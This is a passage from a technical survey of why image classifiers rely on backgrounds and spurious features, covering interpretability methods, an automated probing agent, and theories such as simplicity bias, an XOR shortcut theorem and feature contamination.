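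Rail tracks produced 40 such changes. This is direct evidence that the classifier uses them, although the generator may have changed other things along with the tracks. Graffiti also ranked highly. It is spurious here, but it is painted on the car, so it is not clearly background. The feature most prominent in the photographs, "trains", did not help to explain the decision. Using the tracks seems to have only a small effect on ordinary accuracy. When Bender and colleagues retrained the classifier to ignore them, its average accuracy across combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

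A classifier that doesn't rely on the background is no use for testing such tools. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped a planned Waterbirds test because its DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP models did not seem to pick up the spurious correlation.

### The residual replacement model

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* follows features through all the layers of a transformer. It trains a TopK autoencoder on each layer's output and averages each feature over the patches. It estimates how much feature u in one layer affects the class score through feature d in the next by multiplying the derivative of the score with respect to d, the derivative of d with respect to u, and the difference between u and its usual value. Working backwards from the last layer, it keeps the most important features in each layer. These features form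 a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for much of the class score.

The researchers tested the method on seven ImageNet classes whose spurious features Neuhaus and colleagues had already identified. They examined the circuit of one image per class and each time found a feature that matched the known spurious one, such as a bird feeder for "hummingbird", a river and houses for "gondola", and a tennis court and player for "racket". Disabling these features raised the mean AUC from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix reached a mean AUC of 0.917, but it uses all the training images of each class.

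This is good evidence that background features found in a transformer's inner layers affect its answers. It is weaker evidence that the method can discover unknown features, because the researchers knew what to look for and chose images that contained it. Averaging over patches also discards location, so the circuit alone can't show whether a feature came from the object or its surroundings.

### An automated agent

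In all of these searches, people choose the candidates or at least interpret them. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to do both. The agent has no access to the network's internals. It proposes a feature that may affect the score, generates or edits images to test the idea, and writes a conclusion. It then generates ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. If the scores don't separate well enough, it tries again, for up to ten rounds.

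The researchers tested the agent on 130 recognition systems built to rely on a known attribute, which for 33 of them was a setting such as a kitchen or beach. Each system combined an object detector with a second network that checked for the attribute, and a rule lowered the score when the attribute was missing, so no system had learned its reliance from training images. For strong reliances, a language model judged the agent's description closer to the truth than a competing method's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

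The agent found both attributes in four of the five systems that required two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, but in only one of the five where either attribute was enough. This is a concern for background features, because a real classifier may recognise a cow from either the animal or the pasture.

The agent also reported that CLIP relied on classrooms to recognise teachers. On generated images, CLIP's average match score for "teacher" was 0.22 with a classroom and 0.17 without. The difference was smaller on real photographs, where the scores were 0.25 and 0.23. These scores show that the setting affects the match, but they don't measure how often it would change a label.

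### What human labelling misses

A labeller who sees five pictures per unit can easily miss a feature that the unit responds to only moderately. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features among the fourth- and fifth-ranked units than among the higher-ranked ones, so stopping at the fifth unit probably left many out. They also warn that their method may miss features with no particular location, such as gender, because heatmaps do not reveal them. Blur and compression would be hard to detect for the same reason.

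Neuhaus and colleagues' stricter criteria exclude components whose optimised images show the object and background together, even if the background contributes much of the score. A feature's label can also be too broad. Using edited pictures, Bender and colleagues showed that the "tracks" feature responded to a central view down a receding track, not to rails in general. In transformers, people found middle-layer features harder to interpret than early or late ones, and a list of spurious features will omit any background feature that nobody can name.

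*SpurLens* (2025) avoids some of these problems by asking GPT-4 for 32 possible spurious features for each of the 100 Spurious ImageNet classes, but it can test only the features GPT-4 suggests.

Both large searches of ImageNet also covered only features that raise a class score. If a building lowers the score for "airplane", the unit that responds to the building has a negative weight for that class and ranks near the bottom of Singla and Feizi's list. Neuhaus and colleagues' labellers saw only the training images with the highest values of α. So neither search would identify a background that makes a classifier miss a clearly visible object.

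## Theory of backgrounds that predict the label

If a bird's shape always determines its label, a network could classify every training picture correctly without using the water behind the bird. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that linear classifiers can still rely on the background in such cases. In the tasks it studies, the core feature, such as the bird's shape, predicts the label perfectly and a linear classifier can read it, while the background takes only two values and sometimes disagrees with the label. This rules out the simplest explanation for background use in these tasks, which is that the background supplies information missing from unclear birds. The classifiers relied on the background partly because of the geometry of the training set and partly because of how gradient descent works.

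### The geometric skew

Suppose a classifier scores cow over camel as w_c·c + w_b·b, where c measures how cow-like the animal looks (positive for cows, negative for camels) and b is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Many pairs of weights classify every training picture correctly. With cross-entropy loss, gradient descent slowly approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training picture a score of at least 1 for cows and at most −1 for camels.

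Suppose first that c is exactly 1 for every cow and −1 for every camel. A cow on grass requires w_c + w_b ≥ 1, and a cow on sand requires w_c − w_b ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w_c = 1 and w_b = 0, so the max-margin classifier ignores the background. This holds even if 99% of the cows stand on grass, because the classifier depends on which kinds of picture exist, not how many of each.

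However, some real cows are harder to recognise than others. If 45 cows stand on grass and 5 on sand, the least distinct cow on grass is probably harder to recognise than the least distinct cow on sand, because there are more cows on grass. Let c be 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second, with the same pattern for camels but grass and sand swapped. The table compares the smallest weights that ignore the background with the smallest weights overall.

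| w_c | w_b | Size, √(w_c² + w_b²) | Hardest training cow on grass | Hardest training cow on sand | New cow with c = 0.5 on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 (wrong) |

The second classifier needs weights only half as large. The grass helps it classify the indistinct cows, and the few cows on sand are distinct enough to outweigh the sand. It fails on an indistinct cow on sand, which the training set did not contain.

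Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority pictures from the object alone, divided by the size needed to classify all the pictures that way. They prove that when b is ±1, the max-margin classifier's background weight lies roughly between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is close to 1, the upper bound is close to zero. If r is close to zero, the weight is at least about 1, so switching the background changes the score by at least about 2, enough to reverse the answer for a picture with a margin of 1.

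The theorem doesn't explain why r should be small, so they rely on measurements for that. After a layer of random ReLU units, both handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs needed larger weights as the number of pictures grew. They suspect that larger sets contain rarer and harder examples.

### The statistical skew

When c is always ±1, the max-margin classifier ignores the background, but gradient descent takes extremely long to reach it. Nagarajan and colleagues solved this case exactly for the loss exp(−margin), where the margin is the score multiplied by the true label. This loss behaves much like cross-entropy. If a share p of the pictures have the usual background and t is the number of steps times the learning rate, then

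w_c + w_b = ln(1 + 2pt) and w_c − w_b = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

For p = 0.9, these formulas give the following weights.

| t | w_c | w_b | w_b / w_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

At the start, all pictures have the same loss, and the average update to w_b is proportional to 2p − 1. Once the classifier is confident about every picture, the gradients are too small to remove the background weight. That weight then matters less only because w_c keeps growing, and w_c grows only logarithmically. With p = 0.5, the two logarithms are equal and w_b stays at zero.

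This classifier still labels cows on sand correctly, because w_c is always larger than w_b. Its use of the background causes errors only if the background is stronger than in training. At t = 10, for example, the background would have to be about 2.2 times as strong.

To test for the same effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of each CIFAR photograph, one with a coloured line that matched the class and one with a line that didn't. They duplicated the matching copies until there were ten for every non-matching one. Duplication adds no new pictures for the network to fit, so the geometry stays the same. A ResNet trained on the duplicated set was more vulnerable to changes in the line than one trained on the balanced set. Both skews are probably present in ordinary datasets and hard to separate.

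### Simplicity bias

Neither skew requires the background to be simpler than the object. A second line of theory starts from simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple predictive features before complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. One piece is enough when all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negatives to the left, but the boundary needs two when the positives lie in a band with negatives on both sides.

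Their theorem concerns data with a one-piece coordinate and a banded coordinate, each of which perfectly predicts the label, plus many noise coordinates. A ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent, soon has large weights on the one-piece coordinate, while its weights on the banded coordinate barely change. A network with the largest possible margin would use both coordinates, so reasoning from margins alone would give the wrong prediction here.

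The image version joins an MNIST digit to a CIFAR photograph of a car or truck, and either half determines the label. The Dominoes images follow this design. When Shah and colleagues randomly replaced the CIFAR half, four CNNs, including a ResNet-50, gave essentially the same scores as before, although a network trained to use that half alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Ensembles and adversarial training did not remove the bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that respond to the CIFAR half, so the architecture does not prevent it.

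Networks can rely on a simple feature even when a more complex one is more accurate. In another experiment, the simple coordinate predicted the right label for only 95% of examples, while each banded coordinate predicted it for all of them. Small networks used only the simple coordinate and scored about 95% on test data. When the experimenters removed it, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the bands and scored 100%.

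Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that whether a network learns a background rule or an object rule depends on the amount of data. They treat training as compression, in which the network learns the rule with the smallest total number of bits. The total includes the bits needed to describe the rule and the extra bits needed to encode each picture's label when the rule predicts it imperfectly. Suppose a background rule is right 90% of the time and a perfect object rule takes 900 more bits to describe. The background rule needs 0.47 extra bits per picture, so the object rule has the smaller total after about 1,900 pictures. If the background rule is right 99% of the time, this takes about 11,000 pictures. If it is always right, it needs no extra bits, and the object rule never has the smaller total, however much data there is.

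On coloured digits, the networks changed features in the order the theory predicts, from colour to shape as the data increased. But more data can also increase reliance on a spurious feature. When pictures contain complicated watermarks that reveal their source, the theory predicts that with still more data the networks will switch from using shape alone to using the watermarks as well, because this is more accurate on the training distribution.

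All of this explains background use only if backgrounds are simpler than objects. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that they are, but this is hard to check in photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because the field lacked a general definition of a feature. Their own definition covers only networks with one hidden layer.

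Kirichenko and colleagues' reversed version of Waterbirds gives some evidence against the hypothesis, because their networks relied on a misleading bird about as much as on a misleading background. The two skews can explain this result, since they apply to any spurious feature, but a bias towards simple backgrounds can explain it only if pretraining on ImageNet had already made birds as easy to learn as backgrounds.

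### An XOR label with a linear shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study how a simple spurious feature competes with a harder core feature as a nonlinear network trains. Each input has d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 when they agree. This is the XOR (exclusive or) function, and neither coordinate alone predicts the label. The third coordinate, x₃, equals y except in a fraction λ of cases, so a smaller λ means a stronger correlation. The remaining coordinates are noise. In a bird classification task, x₁ and x₂ are like two markings that identify a bird only in combination, and x₃ is like a background of land or water.

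The network has p hidden units and computes

f(x) = (1/p) Σ_j a_j ReLU(w_j · x).

Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together from small random weights, with logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) and a fresh batch of examples at every step. Four units are enough to represent the right answer, because y = ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|) and each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. The proof tracks each unit's spurious weight, which is its weight on x₃, and its signal weight. The signal weight measures how strongly the unit responds to x₁ − x₂ if its output weight a_j is positive, or to x₁ + x₂ if a_j is negative.

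### How the shortcut takes over

At the start of training, f is close to zero everywhere, so every example has about the same loss. The average of y·x₃ is 1 − 2λ, which is positive. Gradient descent therefore pushes each unit's spurious weight towards the sign of its output weight, so that the unit adds to the score for the label that x₃ predicts. Spurious weights that start with the opposite sign cross zero within about √(log d / d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate.

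After the signs align, the spurious weight w₃ grows exponentially, because each step adds an amount proportional to η(|w₃| + θ), where θ is the scale of the starting weights. The signal weight can also grow exponentially, and nothing suppresses it yet. But because the averages of y·x₁ and y·x₂ are zero, its early growth depends on how well the unit happens to align at the start with the right combination of x₁ and x₂. This makes its early growth smaller than that of w₃ by a factor of roughly √d. After about (log log d)/η steps, the network predicts x₃ on almost every input.

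The last phase takes up most of the training. The margin is now about +γ on majority examples and −γ on minority examples, where γ is an average of the squared spurious weights. Logistic loss multiplies each example's gradient by 1/(1 + e^margin), so as γ grows, the network learns less and less from the majority examples, even though they also contain the XOR pattern. The minority examples still have large gradients, but there are too few of them to have much effect. As a result, the signal weight hardly grows, while the spurious weight continues to rise slowly.

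The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), accuracy after about (log d)/η steps is at least 1 − d^(−C) on majority examples and at most d^(−C) on minority examples, where C is a large constant. As d increases, the two accuracies tend to 1 and 0. An earlier proof showed that the same kind of network learns XOR in about this many steps when there is no shortcut, so the number of steps needed to learn XOR alone does not explain the low minority accuracy.

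The result requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d. In the last phase, the spurious weight changes at each step by about

η w₃ (1 − λ − ψ(γ)), where ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)).

For large γ, this is positive only while λ is smaller than e^(−γ). By the end of the phase, γ is about log log d, so λ must be smaller than about 1/log d. A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528, which makes 1/log d about 0.08. The minority share in Waterbirds is 0.05, but the theorem describes a limit as d grows, so it doesn't establish whether 0.05 is small enough at this size.

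### When exceptions stay common

If λ stays constant as d grows, the spurious weight stops growing when ψ(γ) = 1 − λ. The network's confidence in x₃ then equals the share of examples in which x₃ predicts the label correctly, just as the one-weight model of cows and grass settled at a probability of 90%. The minority examples keep increasing the signal weight.

LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this case with d = 100. When λ was large enough, several of the ten units learned the signal around step 500. In runs with 50 units, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Units with a large signal weight had a small spurious weight and vice versa, and the spurious feature never disappeared entirely.

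They also prove a lemma for an idealised single unit whose output weight has the same size as its spurious weight. Without any signal, the spurious weight settles at √γ*, where γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ). If the signal weight then starts at a small value s₀, it grows exponentially at the rate R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ* and reaches the spurious weight at time

τ* = ln(√γ*/s₀)/R,

with time again measured in steps times the learning rate. For λ = 0.1, γ* is ln 9, or about 2.20, so the spurious weight settles near 1.48 and R is 0.396. With s₀ = 0.01, the signal overtakes it at ln(148)/0.396 = 12.6. The table repeats the calculation for other values of λ.

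| λ | Spurious weight settles near | Growth rate R | Time at which the signal overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.356 | 12.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.396 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 2.14 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 2.63 | 0.014 | 404 |

In this model, the margin on minority examples is proportional to the signal weight minus the spurious weight, so it becomes positive when the signal weight overtakes the spurious weight. Until then, the unit gets every minority example wrong. Cutting the share of minority examples from 10% to 1% makes this period almost five times as long.

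The top row, where 30% of examples are exceptions, shows a limit of the idealisation. The weaker correlation lowers the spurious weight, but the lemma ties the output weight to that value, so the signal also grows more slowly and does not overtake as early as one would expect. The lemma also assumes that the spurious weight has already settled at the start, and it ignores how the growing signal affects the margins until the two weights meet. There is no proof yet that the signal overtakes in a whole network with constant λ.

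### Kernel accounts

Other theories avoid these difficulties by studying the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, in which a very wide network changes its weights so little that it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse this regime under the further assumption that separate parameters process the object and the background. They give the two features strengths β_c and β_s. If a share α of pictures have the usual background, the score from the object initially grows at the rate β_c/2 and the score from the background at β_s(2α − 1)/2. The background therefore leads if

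β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

At α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, this requires the background to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the object. When it is, the expected loss falls below its initial value on majority pictures and rises above it on minority pictures for some time after training starts.

This account covers only early training and takes the strengths as given. The XOR model derives the background's advantage from the features themselves, since x₃ predicts the label on its own and x₁ and x₂ predict it only together. It also follows the network long enough to show that the majority's large margins hold back the signal. In the kernel model, both features exist from the beginning and training only changes how much each counts, so it can't describe a network that fails to form the core feature. The kernel model also assumes separate parameters for the two features, whereas in the XOR simulations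 the units divided between them during training.

Fazla and Hashemi also recorded a ResNet-50's scores while it trained on Waterbirds, using images of landbirds on land with the bird and background separated by hand. The scores for backgrounds alone levelled off much earlier than those for birds alone. Both theories predict a faster start for the background, so this result does not support one over the other.

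### How the theorem relates to earlier experiments

Qiu and colleagues found in experiments that an easier spurious feature delays learning of the core feature. The XOR theorem proves this, with rates, but only for a linear spurious feature and a core feature that is the product of two coordinates. Qiu and colleagues also found that the two features occupy separate units and that the spurious one persists. The new simulations support both findings, but neither has been proved.

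Under the theorem's condition on λ, the signal weights stay close to their random starting size, so retraining the last layer would recover little beyond what random units already provide. The Dominoes networks trained with a perfectly predictive top digit behaved much like this on two of the three datasets.

The theorem describes accuracy only at about (log d)/η steps, so it is compatible with Qiu and colleagues' network eventually succeeding at 99% agreement with longer training.

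The proof also assumes a two-layer network, inputs of ±1, one core and one spurious feature, and examples that never repeat. In the XOR model, the background has an early advantage because the random initial weights barely respond to the core feature. Most Waterbirds networks instead start from ImageNet weights that already distinguish many birds, and the theorem doesn't estimate how much of the background's advantage would remain after pretraining.

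## Theory of backgrounds unrelated to the label

When grass appears behind half the cows and half the camels, the average gradient for a single grass weight is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change it. Theories of spurious features also assume that the background predicts the label, as the shortcut does in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model. However, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Contamination* that a network of ReLU units can learn background features that carry no information about the label, an effect they call feature contamination. They proposed it to explain why deep networks trained to copy CLIP's activations still did badly on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, but their proof covers only a small two-layer network.

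### The data and the network

In their model, a picture is a sum of d₀ features. Each feature is a fixed direction m_j in a d-dimensional input space, with length 1 and at right angles to all the others. A picture contains feature j with strength z_j. If y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, the picture is

x = Σ_core y·z_j·m_j + Σ_background z_j·m_j.

In training, the two classes are equally common. Every strength lies between 0 and 1, has a positive average, and is independent of the label and of the other strengths. Core features point one way for cows and the opposite way for camels, so they determine the label, while background features point the same way for both animals. At test time the core features behave as before, but every background strength lies between −1 and 0.

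The network has m hidden units and computes

h(x) = Σ_k a_k ReLU(w_k · x).

Each output weight a_k is fixed at +1/m or −1/m, chosen at random. Stochastic gradient descent trains the weights w_k from small random values, using a large new batch of pictures at every step. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·h(x)), is zero when a picture's score has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Weight decay shrinks the trained weights slightly at each step.

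### Why the two classes stop cancelling

A unit with a positive output weight adds to the score for "cow". A picture changes such a unit's weights, w_k, only if the unit fires on it and the picture's loss is above zero. The update then moves w_k in the direction of y·x.

Along a core feature, x contains y·z_j, and multiplying by y again gives z_j for either animal. Cows and camels therefore both increase the weight. Along a background feature, x contains just z_j, so cows increase the weight and camels decrease it. In units of η/m, where η is the learning rate, the average change per step in the weight on background feature j is

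½ (E[z_j · 1(fires) | cow] − E[z_j · 1(fires) | camel]).

Here 1(fires) is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. The background is equally strong behind both animals, so the two terms cancel if the unit fires equally often for both, but not if it fires mostly for cows.

The table gives the changes for an average strength of 0.5, ignoring weight decay. It assumes that all pictures still have some loss and that firing doesn't depend on the strength of the feature in question.

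| Unit | Fires for cows | Fires for camels | Change in core weight | Change in background weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, early in training | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| ReLU, later | 95% | 10% | 0.2625 | 0.2125 |
| Linear | always | always | 0.5 | 0 |

In the middle row, the background change is ½ (0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.2125, or about 81% of the change in the core weight. A linear unit passes every input through, so the contributions of cows and camels to the background change always cancel.

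The core features create the imbalance in firing. As the core weights grow, the unit's average response rises for cows and falls for camels. The response is a sum of many independent terms, so it roughly follows a normal distribution. The unit therefore fires on a share of about Φ(average / standard deviation) of each class, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the average response is two standard deviations above zero for cows and two below for camels, the unit fires on about 98% of cows and 2% of camels.

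The growing background weights counteract this imbalance, because they raise the response to camels as well as to cows. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that core features outnumber background features by a factor of about log d₀, but real photographs may well have more background than object. In the simplified calculation above, if there are twice as many background features as core ones, the average response to camels stops falling when the unit fires on camels a third as often as on cows. The background weights still grow at that point, at a rate of about 0.16 instead of 0.21, so the extra background features slow this growth but don't prevent it.

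### The four theorems

The theorems describe behavior as the number of features d₀ grows. O(·) denotes an upper bound up to a constant factor, o(1) a quantity that shrinks to zero, and Θ(1) a quantity that stays between two positive constants. A tilde means that extra factors of log d₀ are allowed. All four results hold with high probability over the random initial weights.

- After Θ̃(m/(η√d)) steps, firing is asymmetric. For each class, a constant share of the units fires on 1 − O(1/√d₀) of that class's pictures and on only o(1) of the other's.
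- After Θ(m/(ηd₀)) steps, a constant share of the units has learned both kinds of feature. If μ_j is the average strength of feature j in training, then Σ_core μ_j (w_k · m_j) = y·Θ(1) and Σ_background μ_j (w_k · m_j) = Θ̃(1), where y is the class for which the unit fires.
- After Θ̃(m/(ηd₀)) steps, the average loss on new pictures like those in training is at most o(1), but the loss under the worst shift in background is Θ̃(1).
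- If the units are linear, every background weight is still at most Õ(1/√d) after the number of steps in the second theorem. This is about the size of the random starting weights.

The theorems require d to be slightly larger than d₀², which makes √d larger than d₀. The asymmetry therefore appears early, and the background weights grow for most of training. Weight decay doesn't stop this growth because the theorems allow only a small amount of decay, much less than the growth per step.

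The third theorem is weaker than the phrase "fails to generalize" in the paper's title suggests. It concerns hinge loss, which is 0.5 for a cow with a score of 0.5 even though the network labels it correctly. The tilde also allows a loss that falls towards zero as slowly as 1/log d₀. So the theorem doesn't establish how many labels a network of a given size would get wrong. It also doesn't cover much longer training, when the loss is zero on most pictures and weight decay has more time to act.

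### How a changed background hides the object

Suppose a cow unit has a weight of 1 on a core feature and 0.8 on a background feature, close to the ratio in the earlier table. A matching camel unit has weights of −1 and 0.8 on the same features. The score is the cow unit's output minus the camel unit's. The next table shows the same cow, with a core strength of 0.5, on four backgrounds.

| Background strength | Cow unit | Camel unit | Score for "cow" |
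|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the training average) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the cow unit's input is 0.5 − 0.56 = −0.06, which the ReLU turns into zero. The cow is as distinct as before, but the unit no longer passes on any information about it. A linear unit with the same weights would still give different outputs for a cow and a camel.

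The score never becomes negative in this example, because the reversed background lowers the camel unit's input too. The network loses its evidence for the right label, whereas a spurious feature gives evidence for the wrong label when it reverses. In a larger network, the label would then depend on whichever units still fire, so errors should look more like guesses than like a consistent confusion of cows with camels.

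### Simulations

Zhang and colleagues simulated a network with 256 hidden units, 256 input dimensions, 32 core features, and 32 background features. The theorems require very different proportions, with many more input dimensions and fewer background features than core features. The simulation drew feature strengths uniformly between 0 and 1 for training, and background strengths uniformly between −1 and 0 for testing.

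The ReLU network's loss quickly approached zero on the training distribution but stayed high on the reversed backgrounds. Its units came to respond positively, on average, to at most one class, and their weights on both core and background features grew. A linear network trained on the same task learned only the core features and had a low loss on both distributions. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because removing the ReLU removed the effect.

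In a second experiment, the network had to output the 32 core strengths instead of a label. A perfect solution would ignore the background, but the ReLU network learned it again.

Zhang and colleagues also relaxed several assumptions at once. The core features of the two classes now lay at different distances from the centre, so a linear classifier couldn't separate them, and both layers of the network had trainable weights and biases. They trained the network with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and tried four activation functions (ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and tanh). With each function, the network learned the background features and had a high loss after the shift.

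The same argument can apply to smooth activation functions, although they never switch off completely. A unit's update is proportional to the slope of its activation function. If inputs from one class usually fall where the function is flat and inputs from the other where it is steep, the updates from the two classes don't cancel.

### Backgrounds with a non-zero average

The change in a background weight is proportional to the feature's average strength. In the simplified calculation, the change is zero if that average is zero, however unevenly the unit fires. The argument therefore requires a nonzero average. It assumes a positive one, but a negative one would work equally well and give the weight the opposite sign.

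A bias, a constant added to a unit's input, would change by ½ (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.425 in the same units. The background weight changes by this amount multiplied by the feature's average strength. This suggests that the background features partly substitute for biases, which the network in the theorems lacks. Adding biases would not necessarily prevent this, because gradient descent would change them and the background weights together. The simulations with trainable biases still showed contamination.

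Many training programs subtract the average image from every input. According to the calculation, this should largely remove the effect in the first layer. It may not do so in later layers, because their inputs often come from ReLUs, which never output negative values, so an active feature has a positive average.

The average also explains an apparent conflict with the balanced cow and camel set. In that example, one number was +1 for grass and −1 for sand, so its average was zero and a ReLU unit would have no reason to learn it. But a network can represent grass and sand as separate features, each with strength 1 when present and 0 when absent. Both then have an average of 0.5, and a cow unit gains the same positive weight on each. (They aren't independent of each other, as the theorems require, but the average change for each is the same.)

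Such a unit gives the same output for a cow on grass as for a cow on sand. This fits the Waterbirds result of Le and colleagues, in which a network trained on balanced backgrounds was almost equally accurate on land and water. If no training picture contained snow, the unit's output would change for a cow on snow, because it would lose the contribution that either grass or sand always made in training. A test that only swaps familiar backgrounds can therefore miss feature contamination completely.

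### Reversed and overlapping features

The theorems involve a severe shift, in which the strength of a background feature can become negative. Negative strength makes sense for a property measured from a midpoint, such as brightness, but not for the presence of an object such as grass, because the amount of grass in a picture can't fall below zero. If the usual background is absent, the score in the cow example falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the predicted label is still correct.

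All the background features also reverse at once. If 32 background features each have a weight v and an average strength of 0.5, they add 16v to a unit's input in training and subtract 16v after the reversal. If only half of them reverse, their total contribution is zero on average, the same as if all were absent. Zhang and colleagues define risk under shift as the worst case over all possible test distributions, so an extreme example is enough for their proof, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of an ordinary change of scene.

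The requirement that features be at right angles is easier to defend. If a background direction overlapped with a core direction, learning one would give the unit some weight on the other, even in a linear network. The assumption rules out this explanation for background learning, which makes the result more surprising. Zhang and colleagues say that their results extend to overlapping features. Overlap may also cause trouble when a network combines features. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) argues that a ReLU keeps only the positive part of the interference between them, so the interference builds up instead of cancelling.

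### What else could put a background into the weights

The background strengths in this model are independent of the label, so spurious correlation can't explain why the background weights grow. This result differs from earlier work such as *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, in which Chen, Huang and colleagues show in theory that standard training learns both spurious features and features that predict the label everywhere. The difference matters in practice because balancing the backgrounds across classes removes a spurious correlation but leaves the conditions for feature contamination in place.

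In Zhang and colleagues' model, background features vary independently of core features and lie in separate directions. They share no noise for the network to subtract, so the background isn't a suppressor either.

The simulated network had 256 units for 64 features, enough to store each feature separately, so a lack of room doesn't explain the mixing. Mixing may be common in ReLU networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) analyses a different set of tasks and finds that ReLU networks tend to learn structured representations that they can reuse across contexts, but that don't give each feature its own part of the network.

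Memorisation depends on a network seeing the same pictures repeatedly. Other theories study memorisation using noise that is independent of the label. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), for example, analyses a two-layer ReLU CNN whose inputs combine such noise with a signal that depends on the label. In the feature contamination theorems, the network never sees the same picture twice, and the batches are so large that the gradient is almost exactly its average over all possible pictures. More training pictures of the same kind would therefore not prevent feature contamination.

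Irrelevant inputs can also disturb weights through chance variation between samples. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) finds that this variation keeps changing the weights of networks that have already learned their task. Larger batches average out this noise, but they don't average out contamination, because the update that causes it has the same direction in every batch.

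### A theorem with the opposite conclusion

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove that an ideal classifier discards features unrelated to the label. They consider training sets from a single domain, such as X-rays, and divide each picture x into class features x_y and independent domain features x_d, which identify it as an X-ray. The classifier's representation z minimises

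I(x; z) − β·I(z; y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets how much predicting the label matters. Keeping x_d would increase the first term without improving the second, so the best representation has I(x_d; z) = 0.

The theorem describes the best possible solution to this problem, whereas Zhang and colleagues follow the weights that gradient descent produces. Ordinary training doesn't include the first term, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice.

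Both results can be true of the same network. Suppose a background feature has a strength of exactly 0.5 in every training picture. Its strength never varies, so z contains no information about it within the training set, and I(x_d; z) is zero. But the average change in its weight is still 0.2125 in the earlier example, because that calculation uses only the average strength. If the feature disappears at test time, the unit's response falls. Zhang and colleagues' proof does assume that strengths vary. Still, zero mutual information on the training set doesn't guarantee that a new background will have no effect.

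Yang and colleagues support their theorem by testing whether networks can detect pictures from another domain. They set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures. A detector using a pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on single-domain data also accepted 38.9% of pictures from other domains, compared with 0.9% for a method that used a pretrained network without fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning hid or removed information about the domain. The result is weaker evidence against contamination, because a unit that mixes object and background gives a low output both for a faint object and for an unfamiliar background, and a detector may not be able to distinguish the two cases.

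*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) disagrees more directly about training, arguing that cross-entropy loss does little to make a network preserve domain features and that weight decay discourages them. The first claim holds for a linear unit, but a ReLU unit that fires mostly for one class receives a steady update along any background feature with a non-zero average. The paper's evidence comes from fine-tuning DINOv2 on a single domain. As training continued, the model's activations occupied fewer dimensions and its errors in detecting unfamiliar pictures generally rose. DINOv2 begins with detailed information about many domains, so fine-tuning can reduce that information overall and still add weight to the backgrounds in the fine-tuning set. Zhang and colleagues' network starts from small random weights, so any consistent growth is easy to see.

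## Theory of memorising the backgrounds of single images

A network that trains repeatedly on the same images can learn to associate one patch of grass with the label "cow", even if grass in general does not predict the label. Unlike feature contamination, this memorisation comes from fitting individual training images.

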